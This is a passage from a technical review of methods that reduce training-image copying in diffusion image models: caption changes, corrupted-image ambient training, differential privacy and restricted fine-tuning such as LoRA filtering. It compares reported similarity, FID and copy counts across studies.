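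Adding similar pictures may not always help, either. If models memorize examples with common features first, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found, adding pictures that share a photograph's features could cause the model to memorize that photograph earlier. The effect probably depends on whether the added pictures combine those features in new ways or repeat the same combination.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

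Newer caption methods try to disrupt the link between picture and text without losing the caption's meaning. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPAN*, add strong noise to a random selection of the tokens in each caption. If τ is a token's vector, training replaces it with

τ′ = τ + z · W · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, W is the noise strength, and z is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise. Their best results used W = 1.7, compared with 0.1 for the noise that Somepalli and colleagues added. They again fine-tuned on 10,000 LAION pictures, with a baseline similarity of 0.615 and FID of 18.2. At P = 0.6, similarity was 0.438 and FID was 18.0. At P = 0.3, they were 0.491 and 15.9.

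Leaving some tokens without noise mainly preserved image quality. Adding noise to every token left similarity about the same, at 0.444, but raised FID to 20.4. The method did not beat multiple captions, which Xu and colleagues list at 0.420 with an FID of 16.8. Combining the two lowered similarity to 0.378 but raised FID to 18.5. Xu and colleagues did not report how well the outputs followed their prompts, which matters because the method corrupts the text.

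Another approach adds accurate details to captions instead of noise. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) uses an object detector to find what is in each picture and roughly where. Simple templates turn this into new captions, such as the original caption followed by "with a dog in the top-left". Each training step uses one version of the caption, drawn at random but with better odds for versions that CLIP rates as closer to the picture.

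The method's reported copy rate was 2.6%, compared with 3.2% for a model from Somepalli and colleagues and 7.4% for the standard Stable Diffusion 2.1. FID was similar, at 8.1 compared with 7.9 and 8.3. But the CLIP score was only 23.1, compared with 30.5 and 27.8, so the outputs matched their prompts much less well. This is surprising for a method meant to preserve the meaning of captions.

The reduction in copying is also uncertain. Chen, Vice and colleagues compared their model with other models, not with an otherwise identical one trained on ordinary captions. They counted copies with their own detector and set its threshold using 1,200 pairs of pictures. About 200 of those pairs were copies of style and only about 25 were near-exact copies, so the reported rates may mostly reflect stylistic resemblance, which most other studies exclude.

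Joo and colleagues propose a training-free method that strengthens the influence of the prompt's words, even though an unusually strong prompt contribution is a sign of memorization. In the early steps of generation, the method spreads the network's attention across neighbouring tokens so that no single token dominates. It also doubles the weight of the prompt's words throughout generation and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth.

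On memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered the average SSCD score from 0.547 to 0.209. The CLIP score for how well pictures matched their prompts also fell, from 0.303 to 0.269, as did the score from ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer (from 0.06 to −0.26). In DeepFloyd IF, template copies fell from 56 of 144 outputs to 29, and the scores for prompt fidelity and preference fell too. With the other changes in place, doubling the weight of the words improved the match to the prompt and left similarity to training images about the same.

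The losses on ordinary prompts can be much smaller if the method runs only when a detector flags a prompt as memorized. Joo and colleagues tried this with the detector from Wen and colleagues, set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary prompts. The average preference score on ordinary prompts fell by less than 0.01. But the detector missed some memorized prompts, so the average SSCD score across all memorized prompts fell only to 0.348.

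### Changing only the generation step

Joo and colleagues' method is one of many that act only at generation time, so developers can add them to a finished model without retraining it. Chen, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, used prompts for which 45% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs had an SSCD score above 0.5. Adding random words to the prompts reduced this to 15%, but the CLIP score fell from 28.0 to 22.6. Their own method, which steers each generation away from the nearest training picture, reduced the share to zero with a CLIP score of 27.0. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the method steers by the same SSCD score that the test uses. The method also has to search the training data during generation. Other methods detect a likely copy and start again, which adds delay (*Broken Memories*, 2026). Kim and No avoid this delay by changing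 only the encoded prompt. All of these methods leave the stored pictures in the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can enforce such a safeguard, but anyone who downloads the weights can switch it off. Even removing some of the weights may not be enough, since *Finding DoRI* reports that copies can return after pruning. Caption changes during training can prevent some of the storage, so they are more useful for models with public weights.

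### From 10,000 pictures to billions

Most of the evidence for caption changes during training comes from one setup, in which Stable Diffusion 2.1 is fine-tuned on about 10,000 LAION pictures, with each picture used about 160 times. Training from scratch uses far more pictures and usually far fewer passes through them. Copying is common in the small setup even without duplicates, whereas at web scale it seems to be concentrated among pictures with hundreds of copies. The test with duplicates is therefore the most relevant, but its repeated pictures were only five times as likely to be drawn during training as the others. It is uncertain whether 20 captions would protect a picture that occurs 1,000 times.

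The tests also don't report template copies separately. New captions might not help much with these, because a captioning model could describe every version of the same showroom in nearly the same words. But those words would also fit many other rooms, so they should be less likely to make the model reproduce that one. No published experiment seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

The remedies also differ in how much work they take. Twenty captions for each of two billion pictures would be 40 billion captions. Somepalli and colleagues suggest finding groups of near-duplicates and writing new captions only for those. Developers could use a loose similarity threshold to find them, since a false match would change a caption without deleting a picture.

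Wen and colleagues propose that their measure of the prompt's contribution also be used during training to find and exclude risky examples. This adds about 10% to the training time. A developer could use the same measure to choose which pictures to recaption, although Wen and colleagues tested only excluding them.

Larger experiments suggest that varied captions wouldn't harm a model, but none measured copying by image generators. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training text-to-image models, reports better performance with five machine-written captions per picture than with one. The researchers trained on ImageNet-22K, a collection of millions of photographs, and the advantage grew when they used fewer pictures. *Captured by Captions* (2025) measured memorization in CLIP models trained on about three million captioned pictures. More captions per picture reduced memorization and improved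 recognition. But CLIP only matches pictures with text, so it can't output a copy.

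## Does training on corrupted images prevent copying?

After deduplication and recaptioning, the model still trains on intact images. Ambient training corrupts the images first, for example by deleting most of their pixels, and uses a loss that still trains the model to generate clean ones. In small experiments it reduces copying, sometimes greatly. But heavy corruption lowers image quality, and no version guarantees that a particular training image won't be copied.

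### Learning from pictures with missing pixels

*Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) deletes each pixel of a training image with probability p before training starts. Training a denoiser as usual and scoring it only on the remaining pixels fails, because the network could fill every gap with grey and still reach the lowest possible loss.

Their solution is to delete a few more pixels:

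1. Take a picture x that already has gaps, with a mask A marking the pixels that survive.
2. Delete a further fraction δ of the survivors, usually 10%, leaving a smaller mask Ã.
3. Add Gaussian noise and give the network only the pixels in Ã, along with the mask itself.
4. Compare the network's guess with the picture on all the pixels in A, including those just deleted.

If multiplying by a mask sets the missing pixels to zero, the loss is

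‖A · (D(Ã · (x + σε), Ã) − x)‖²

The network can't distinguish the new gaps from the original ones, so it has to predict the missing pixels well in all of them. Daras and colleagues compare this to an exam in which the students don't know which questions the teacher will grade. When p is 80% and δ is 10%, the second deletion removes 2% of all pixels and leaves 82% missing, so the loss measures the error on only about one missing pixel in 41. Daras and colleagues proved that this is enough in theory, provided every missing pixel has some chance of being measured. The best prediction under this loss is then the average of the clean pictures that could lie behind the visible pixels.

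Generation is less exact. The sampler needs a denoiser for whole noisy pictures, but the network has learned to work on pictures with gaps. Daras and colleagues therefore choose one random mask and apply it at every step, which is an approximation. The FID scores show what the method costs as more pixels go missing:

| Missing pixels | CelebA-HQ portraits | AFHQ animal faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
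| None | 3.26 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 4.18 | 4.47 | 11.70 |
| 60% | 6.08 | 10.11 | 28.88 |
| 80% | 11.19 | 16.78 | 46.27 |
| 90% | 25.53 | 41.00 | – |

Quality falls fastest on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its pictures are so small that each pixel matters more.

Researchers tested memorization by fine-tuning DeepFloyd IF on 3,000 CelebA portraits. When the portraits were clean, the model often produced near-identical copies. When 80% of their pixels were deleted, the model's 10,000 outputs were clearly less similar to their nearest training portraits, and the researchers saw no near-copies, though the generated faces were somewhat worse. In models trained on all of CelebA, similarity fell further as corruption increased.

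Liu, Guan and colleagues compared ambient training with other methods on CIFAR-10 in *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024). They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was at most 0.4 times its average distance to the fifty nearest. Out of 65,536 outputs, ordinary training produced 111 copies and ambient training produced 22. At a looser threshold of 0.6, the counts were 2,030 and 851, respectively. Adding noise to the training images without a loss that corrects for it produced 197 copies at the strict threshold and very poor images, with an FID of 94.6.

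In this comparison, ambient training raised FID only from 8.81 to 11.7, which probably understates the loss of image quality. Daras and colleagues list the same 11.7 for CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels missing, so Liu and colleagues may have used that setting. If so, the fair baseline is the 1.85 that the same design achieved on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues' own method did better on both measures, with 14 copies and an FID of 8.34. It trains separate models on parts of the dataset, averages them periodically, and skips pictures whose loss is unusually low. A 2025 follow-up, *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, lowered the number of copies to 10 and notes that ambient training also takes considerable time.

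Deleting scattered pixels from an image can leave enough information to restore it closely. Daras and colleagues tested how well their models could restore portraits from the surviving pixels. The typical error was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 80% of the pixels missing, and about 0.07 with 90% missing. Both are well below the 0.15 limit that Nasr and colleagues used to count copies from Stable Diffusion. A model that memorized a portrait's surviving pixels could therefore, in principle, fill in the rest and output a recognisable copy. This is an inference from the restoration results, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that such copying doesn't happen often.

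### Learning from noisy pictures

The 2023 method can't handle training pictures that contain noise. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* solved this problem in 2024 with a formula that links denoising to probability. Let p(y) be the probability density of noisy pictures at noise strength σ, and let E[x | y] be the average of the clean pictures that could have produced y, which is the best guess at the clean picture. Tweedie's formula is

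∇ log p(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

The left side, called the score, points in the direction in which the likelihood of the noisy image increases fastest. According to the formula, this is also the direction from the noisy image to the best guess at the clean one.

Suppose each training picture is xₙ, a clean picture with noise of strength σₙ already added. The training program adds more noise until the total strength is σ. The result, y, is then a clean picture with noise of strength σ, but also a training picture with noise of strength √(σ² − σₙ²). Both descriptions concern the same y, so they must give the same score. Applying Tweedie's formula to each gives

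(E[x | y] − y) / σ² = (E[xₙ | y] − y) / (σ² − σₙ²)

A network can learn E[xₙ | y] in the ordinary way, because the training program has xₙ. The best guess at the clean picture, which the program never sees, then follows:

E[x | y] = y + σ² / (σ² − σₙ²) · (E[xₙ | y] − y)

For example, if σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, the fraction is 4/3. Suppose y = 4 and the best guess at the noisy training value is 1, which is 3 below y. The best guess at the clean value is then 4/3 × 3 = 4 below y, which is 0.

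The fraction grows without limit as σ approaches σₙ, so the formula increasingly magnifies small errors in the network's guess. At σ = 1.1σₙ it multiplies them by almost six. The formula doesn't apply below σₙ, because no training picture has that little noise.

For those lower levels, the researchers add a consistency loss. A denoiser is consistent if its guess from a noisy picture equals the average of its guesses after the sampler has removed some of the noise. A good weather forecast has the same property: today's forecast for Sunday should equal the average of the forecasts that tomorrow might bring. In symbols,

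D(y, σ) = E[D(y′, σ′)]

where y′ is a less noisy picture that the sampler produces from y. The researchers proved that only one denoiser is both correct above σₙ and consistent at every level, and that it is the correct one throughout. In practice, training runs one short sampling step, compares the guesses before and after it, and penalises the difference. This makes training slower.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on FFHQ, a set of high-resolution portraits, after adding noise to the compressed version of each portrait. At the middle of three noise settings, they mixed 0.53 parts picture with 0.85 parts noise. With the consistency loss, FID stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned on clean portraits up to this setting. Without the loss, the outputs became blurrier as the noise increased, because generation stopped at an average of the clean pictures that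 could have produced each noisy one.

To test memorization, the researchers added heavy noise to the training portraits and had each model restore them. Restorations from the model fine-tuned at the middle setting were less similar to the training set than those from the model fine-tuned on clean portraits. The researchers published the distribution of similarity scores but no count of copies, so it is hard to say how many portraits the method protected. The ambient loss did not work in preliminary tests with fewer than 100 pictures, where memorization is usually worst.

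### What Stable Diffusion XL could restore

The researchers also applied this kind of test to the original SDXL, using 10,000 random pictures from LAION. In one version, they used an object detector to cover whole faces or large objects, then filled the hole with SDXL's inpainting model. Some results matched the original almost pixel for pixel, but only when the researchers supplied the picture's caption. In the other version, they added so much noise to the compressed picture that SDXL's single best estimate of the original was a blur. Full generation from the same noisy input still sometimes produced a near-identical picture, even without a caption.

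The noise test found many more near-identical pictures than ordinary generation did, which is expected since each trial starts from a degraded copy of the target. It detects memorization, as defined here, better than replication, because a user who doesn't already have part of the picture can't give the model that starting point. The comparison also doesn't show how well SDXL would restore photographs outside its training set, which its developers haven't disclosed. The results for covered faces are stronger evidence, because the visible part of a picture doesn't determine the exact face.

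Nasr and colleagues had run a smaller test that included the missing control. They covered the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, generated 5,000 completions of each and kept the ten that a membership test ranked highest. The completions were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on the picture than when it hadn't. Part of a training picture can therefore help recover the rest from a model, though their models were much smaller than SDXL.

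### Using noisy pictures only at high noise

The third version drops the requirement that the model never train on clean pictures. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) splits training at a chosen noise strength, σₙ. Below σₙ, the network trains on clean pictures in the ordinary way, and above it, the network trains with the ambient loss on one noisy version of each picture.

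The reasoning is that the early, high-noise part of generation sets the overall composition, and the later part adds detail. If the model hasn't memorized compositions, it can use fine texture from the training set without reproducing whole pictures. The program draws the noise for each picture only once, before training, because with fresh noise every time the network could average the noise away and learn the original.

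Shah and colleagues trained models from scratch on small datasets and tuned σₙ so that image quality roughly matched or beat that from ordinary training. They generated 50,000 images from each model and measured similarity with DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. The last column uses their strictest similarity threshold, which is meant to identify exact copies.

| Dataset | Training pictures | FID, ordinary → ambient | Copies, ordinary → ambient |
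|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 25.10 → 23.91 | 56.6% → 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 10.46 → 10.36 | 43.4% → 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 14.73 → 14.26 | 0.08% → 0.06% |
| FFHQ | 300 | 16.21 → 15.05 | 47.9% → 29.9% |
| FFHQ | 1,000 | 12.26 → 11.30 | 33.9% → 7.5% |
| FFHQ | 3,000 | 6.42 → 6.46 | 0.46% → 0.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 50.20 → 47.19 | 25.9% → 5.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3,000 | 40.66 → 39.87 | 6.1% → 4.0% |

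The method clearly reduces copying at 300 and 1,000 pictures, with no loss of quality by this measure. At 3,000 it does much less, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the dataset grows. On CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, there was hardly any exact copying left to prevent, which partly explains the small benefit there. But at their loosest threshold on FFHQ, 21.6% of the ordinary model's outputs still counted as potentially memorized, and the new method lowered this only to 20.1%. These results don't show that the method would help a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, where the problem is a small number of heavily repeated ones.

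Training only on noisy pictures prevented slightly more copying than the combined method but produced much worse images. With 1,000 FFHQ portraits, exact copies fell to 6.5%, compared with 7.5% for the combined method, but FID (lower is better) was 25.6 instead of 11.3. Training on portraits with missing pixels gave 10.1% exact copies and an FID of 15.7. The combined method is the best of the three for most purposes, but a hospital that must not expose its scans might still prefer a method that never trains on clean pictures.

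Captions can still lead to copying when the training images are corrupted, because a caption that belongs to one picture identifies it however noisy the picture is. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 10,000 LAION pictures, their method lowered dataset similarity only from 0.649 to 0.636. Adding the method to the training-time caption changes of Somepalli and colleagues lowered the score from 0.573 to 0.547, and adding it to the approach of Wen and colleagues lowered it from 0.300 to 0.267. Most of the improvement in those combined models came from the treatment of the text.

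### Which noise levels cause copying?

In theory, the combined method shouldn't prevent copying. Shah and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained high-noise part would produce one of the noisy training images. A perfect low-noise part, trained on clean images, would then turn it into a clean training image, the only kind it can return. Any protection must come from the network learning at least one part imperfectly.

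They suggest that it fails in the high-noise part because noise has no pattern to compress and is therefore hard to memorize. Nasr and colleagues' pure-noise canaries raise some doubt about this, although they showed only a trace in the loss, not that the model could reproduce the noise.

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*. They trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which copied in 92.2% of its outputs, and another on all 50,000, which never copied. They then generated images with one model but switched to the other over part of the noise range. Switching at medium noise, with σ between 0.14 and 8.4, stopped the first model from copying and made the second copy in 92.2% of its outputs. Switching at higher or lower noise made almost no difference.

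The perfect denoiser copies training images at low noise but not at high noise. At very low noise, training covers only a small region around each image, and outside those regions a real network behaves differently from the perfect denoiser. Real networks copy at intermediate noise levels, where one image dominates the best guess and the training examples still cover most of the inputs that occur during sampling.

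This helps explain why the choice of σₙ matters. Shah and colleagues found the best trade-offs on 300 FFHQ portraits with σₙ between 0.4 and 4. The added noise was too weak to hide the pictures at lower values, while at higher values the network learned the crucial medium noise levels from clean pictures, and copying returned. The network can apparently learn from clean pictures safely, but only at low enough noise levels.

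Dodson and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy: leaving the dangerous noise levels out of training. On 2,000 photographs of cars, skipping σ from 1 to 5 reduced copying from 78.8% to 0.7% and improved FID from 3.72 to 2.35. On 1,024 greyscale portraits, skipping a wide range reduced copying from 75% to 9%, although skipping narrower ranges gave a better balance between reducing copying and preserving image quality. They didn't compare this method with ambient training, but it needs no corrupted data or special loss.

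The car experiment also directly tested unrelated filler. Adding 2,000 pictures of random noise as a second class, a method Dodson and colleagues call "Dummy", reduced copying to 9.0% and FID to 2.58. Dummy data can evidently work on a small dataset, though part of the benefit may come from less exposure to each car, which would have been halved if training drew equally from both classes.

### A reply to the long-tail argument

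Shah and colleagues also answer Feldman's argument that learning well may require memorizing rare examples. They adapt it to a denoiser at one fixed noise level and prove that

error ≥ error on unseen data + τ · error on groups seen once

Here τ is the expected frequency of a group of pictures that appears exactly once in the training set. If many groups are rare but not negligible, τ is large enough that a model performs noticeably worse when it doesn't fit those single examples.

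Noise merges groups of pictures. Suppose a common kind of picture lies at 0 and a rare kind, with only one training example, lies at 4. They are easy to tell apart under noise of strength 0.5 but almost indistinguishable at strength 10. The rare kind then becomes part of a larger group, and a denoiser can do well without storing its one example. As more groups merge, the long tail disappears and τ falls. On this account, a good model may need to memorize at low noise but not at the high noise levels where the method withholds the clean pictures.

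The argument is a persuasive reason to think that a model can produce good images without copying. However, it treats one noise level at a time and illustrates the merging with Gaussian clusters. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analyzed the complete method.

### Repeated pictures may undo the corruption

Ambient training appears to have a weakness with duplicated images, which are the ones large models copy most often. If a picture occurs many times in the dataset and each copy is corrupted differently, the copies together may reveal the original. This is an inference from how the methods work, as the ambient papers don't report a controlled test of it.

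Suppose each copy loses 80% of its pixels at random. The chance that a given pixel survives in at least one of k copies is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

If each corrupted copy shows a random 20% of an image's pixels, ten copies together show 89% of them and twenty show almost 99%. With 100 copies, practically every pixel appears in at least one. For Gaussian noise, averaging k copies divides the noise strength by √k, so 100 copies reduce it to a tenth. Training a network with a squared-error loss has much the same effect as averaging the copies. At high noise, where the network can't distinguish the copies, the prediction that minimizes the loss is close to their average.

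A developer could prevent this by giving all exact duplicates the same mask or noise, but would first have to find them, and could then simply delete them. Near-duplicates are harder to handle, because if one copy is slightly cropped, the same mask covers different parts of the scene. Template copies, such as images of the same showroom with different floors, could be the worst case, because ambient training would hide each floor but reveal the shared showroom. Ambient training therefore seems to complement deduplication rather than replace it.

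A simple test would be to repeat chosen images in a CIFAR-10 training set, as López Amado and colleagues did, corrupt each copy separately, and count how often the originals appear in the model's output.

A developer can avoid some of the quality loss by mixing in clean pictures that don't need protection. In *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024), a CIFAR-10 model trained on 30% clean and 70% mildly noisy pictures reached an FID of 2.42, compared with 2.07 for one trained on 90% clean pictures. FID measures image quality, not copying. Recent work such as *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) likewise uses the approach to learn more from limited data.

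### Differentially private training

Daras and colleagues and Shah and colleagues are clear that their methods come with no strict privacy guarantee. Differential privacy provides one. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by a single picture and any set O of possible results,

Pr[result from one dataset is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from the other is in O] + δ

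With ε = 1, adding a picture to the dataset can make training at most 2.7 times as likely to produce a model that reproduces it, apart from the very small allowance δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak, even if the protection is better in practice. The guarantee extends to anything someone later does with the model, including generating pictures. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' objection that this research protects the training process and not the generated images.

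The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each picture in a training step, the program calculates how that picture would change the network's weights and shrinks the change if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then averages the changes and adds random noise scaled to the limit. The limit keeps any single picture from having much influence on the weights, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

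Nasr and colleagues tried training diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. Training consistently diverged, even at an ε of around 50, and either clipping or noise alone was enough to make it fail. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) gives two reasons why diffusion models are harder to train this way than classifiers. They need far more steps (800,000 in one standard CIFAR-10 setup, compared with fewer than 80,000 for a classifier), and their training already involves random noise, to which DP-SGD adds more.

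The failure wasn't inherent to diffusion models. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022) had already trained one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 by averaging over 32 draws of noise for each picture before limiting that picture's influence, though with a very poor FID of 97.7. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved this to 69.0 without public data. Its model learns first from blurry averages of many pictures, then from synthetic pictures that match the dataset's overall texture, and finally from the real pictures through DP-SGD. Each stage adds enough noise to preserve the privacy guarantee.

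At ε = 1, where the guarantee is much stronger, the CIFAR-10 FID was 120.4. Simpler or more uniform images gave better results. At ε = 10, FID was 20.0 for CelebA portraits and 20.3 for Camelyon medical images. These experiments used networks with only 3.8 million weights, so larger ones might do better. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) still describes DP-SGD as the predominant technique for diffusion models.

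Ambient training with 80% of the pixels missing had a better CIFAR-10 FID, at 46.3, than private training at ε = 10. The networks differed, so the gap only roughly indicates how much image quality is lost in exchange for a privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues found between 101 and 148 copies with their version of DP-SGD, compared with 111 for ordinary training. However, they scaled the noise to the size of the gradient to keep training stable, while the standard privacy guarantee depends on noise scaled to a fixed limit, so their result isn't evidence against differential privacy.

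Repetition weakens this guarantee too. The definition compares datasets that differ by one picture. If a picture occurs k times, the bound for removing all its copies grows to roughly kε. With 100 copies and ε = 1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee. A developer would need to remove duplicates before private training as well.

Starting from a public model reduces how much a network has to learn privately. *DP-SAPF* (2026) fine-tunes versions of Stable Diffusion, but its privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images. Gong and colleagues avoid public data partly because it can contain private information.

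*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) combines corruption with a privacy guarantee. It treats a blurred version of each picture as public, trains on the blurred pictures first, and then uses private training to learn the detail that the blur removed. Ordinary training still gave a much lower FID, and the guarantee doesn't protect anything still visible in the blurred version.

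## Can a model be adapted to unseen data without copying it?

Training a model on an unfamiliar domain could reduce copying of training images if out-of-distribution prompts cause it, but no controlled experiment has shown that they do. A hospital that wants synthetic chest X-rays, for example, could train a general image model on real ones. This remedy could itself lead to copying, because developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it on the few pictures they have, and models copy most from small datasets.

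### Copying that begins during fine-tuning

When Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION pictures without adding duplicates, its closest-matching outputs were more similar to the training pictures than those pictures were to each other. They concluded that this copying developed during fine-tuning, because the original model, which was also trained on LAION data, had much lower similarity to the same 10,000 pictures. Longer fine-tuning raised similarity further.

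A random sample of LAION is a familiar domain for Stable Diffusion, so fine-tuning can cause copying even when the model has little new to learn.

### Training only a few of the weights

One way to limit copying is to let fine-tuning change only part of the network. Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *MemControl*, searched for the best part to change. They write the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + ω · Δ

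where θ₀ holds the original weights, Δ the changes, and ω a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not. The search proposes a choice of ω, fine-tunes a model with it, and scores the result on both image quality and memorization. For memorization, it uses the size of the prompt's contribution, the warning sign that Wen and colleagues identified. An evolutionary algorithm then proposes better choices.

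Dutt and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 110,000 chest X-rays with their radiology reports. They first searched for the best weights to adjust. Using the full dataset for this search would have taken too much computing, so they used 1% of it plus 100 X-rays repeated 50 times each, which made the model memorize enough to measure. They then fine-tuned on the full dataset, adjusting only the selected 0.019% of the denoising network's weights. They used SV-DIFF, an existing method that changes how strongly each layer uses the patterns it already has.

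| What fine-tuning could change | FID | X-rays extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 323.8 | 0 |
| All weights of the denoising network | 35.8 | 356 |
| All weights, with random words added to captions | 67.5 | 320 |
| Attention layers only | 40.3 | 358 |
| Standard SV-DIFF | 12.8 | 63 |
| MemControl's selection | 11.9 | 28 |
| MemControl's selection, with Wen and colleagues' training method | 11.3 | 16 |

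The original model copied no X-rays, but it also could not generate them. Among the fine-tuned models, those that copied least also had the best FID, so restricting the changes did not reduce image quality here. Most of the benefit came from SV-DIFF, which cut the number of extracted X-rays from 356 to 63 before any search. Training fewer weights is not enough by itself, since fine-tuning only the attention layers led to as much copying as fine-tuning the whole model.

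These counts may include some false matches, because the extraction method searches for groups of nearly identical outputs and chest X-rays of different patients look similar. However, the fully fine-tuned model also reproduced small artefacts from particular X-rays when run with different seeds, which is hard to explain without copying.

Dutt and colleagues then applied the selection they had found on X-rays to Imagenette, the set of everyday photographs. The attack extracted 226 images after full fine-tuning (FID 11.0) and 108 after their method (FID 6.3). It also extracted 105 from the original model, either because that model had already memorized some of these photographs or because the attack produces false alarms. Either way, their method yielded only three more than the original model. This suggests that developers may be able to reuse a selection without repeating the compute-heavy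 search, though one transfer between two datasets is limited evidence.

### Low-rank updates

The most popular way to fine-tune cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a layer's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, a rank of 4 means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Users share the resulting small files, also called LoRAs, on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face.

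A lower LoRA rank leaves less room to store training images. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* reports that Gu and colleagues found memorization increased with rank, and it describes memorization under standard LoRA training as relatively weak. It is less clear how much a low rank reduces image quality. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares ranks from 2 to 32 on CIFAR-10, notes that controlled evidence on this is lacking.

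Results from language models are similarly mixed. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), an attack that detects training text worked better as the rank rose to about 50, then stopped improving. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA produced text with a lower median similarity to the training text than the original model did. These results may not hold for image models.

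A model can copy a picture even when it is fine-tuned at the lowest possible rank. In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a single picture with rank-1 updates, leaving the layers that read the text prompt unchanged, and the model eventually reproduced the picture. A low rank probably limits how many pictures a model can store, but it can't guarantee that a particular picture won't be copied.

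### Filtering a finished LoRA

Someone who downloads a LoRA usually has neither its training pictures nor any control over how its creator trained it. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* proposes a remedy that needs only the LoRA and the original model. It splits the update into separate parts,

BA = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one pattern of inputs, vᵢ, and produces one pattern of outputs, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The original weight matrix splits up in the same way, and its K strongest parts define the layer's main directions. The filter scores each part of the update by how far it lies within those directions:

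aᵢ = ‖P uᵢ‖² · ‖Q vᵢ‖²

Here P and Q keep only the portion of a pattern that lies along the main output and input directions. The score is 1 for a part that lies entirely within these directions and 0 for a part whose input or output pattern lies entirely outside them. A random part would score K²/(mn) on average, which is 0.09 for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights with 300 main directions. The hard version of the filter deletes every part that scores below this average, while the soft version multiplies each part by its score.

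The method assumes that useful adaptation mostly reuses what the model already does, while memorizing a particular picture requires something unrelated. To test this, the researchers trained LoRAs on data that included 50 pictures, each repeated 50 times. Keeping only the high-scoring parts of the LoRAs reduced similarity to the repeated pictures to the original model's level, while keeping only the low-scoring parts left similarity high and made the images worse.

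They then compared the soft filter with removing the repeated copies before fine-tuning. The table shows the SSCD score between outputs and the repeated pictures, and a predicted aesthetic score, where higher is better.

| Dataset and model | SSCD, no remedy | SSCD, soft filter | SSCD, deduplicated | Aesthetic score, no remedy → soft filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 5.08 → 5.43 |
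| Pokémon, SDXL | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 4.87 → 5.71 |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 5.46 → 5.67 |
| CelebA-HQ, SDXL | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 4.72 → 6.13 |
| LAION art, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 5.78 → 5.97 |
| LAION art, SDXL | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 5.42 → 6.01 |

The filter lowered similarity in every case, and the outputs matched their prompts better. But all six filtered scores stayed above the usual threshold of 0.5, as did the scores of the deduplicated models. The hard version got below it in only two cases, both with Stable Diffusion 1.5, scoring 0.44 on CelebA-HQ and 0.49 on LAION art.

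Aesthetic scores may have risen because the filter removes much of the LoRA, bringing the outputs closer to those of the original model, which may simply look better. Neither the aesthetic score nor the match to the prompt measures whether the LoRA still does what its creator intended. In another test, on 20 LoRAs for the Flux family of image models, ten raters compared the filter with four other remedies and judged it the best at suppressing the copyrighted character or likeness for all 20. With a LoRA made to draw the cartoon character Goku, the filter therefore suppressed what the LoRA was meant to produce.

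The filter may work less well in unfamiliar domains because it keeps changes that resemble what the original model already does. The experiments used cartoon characters, portraits and art, which Stable Diffusion already draws well. Learning to draw X-rays may require changes outside the model's main directions, and the filter would weaken those changes along with any memorized scans. Nobody seems to have tested the filter on such data.

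### Generating a new domain with a frozen model

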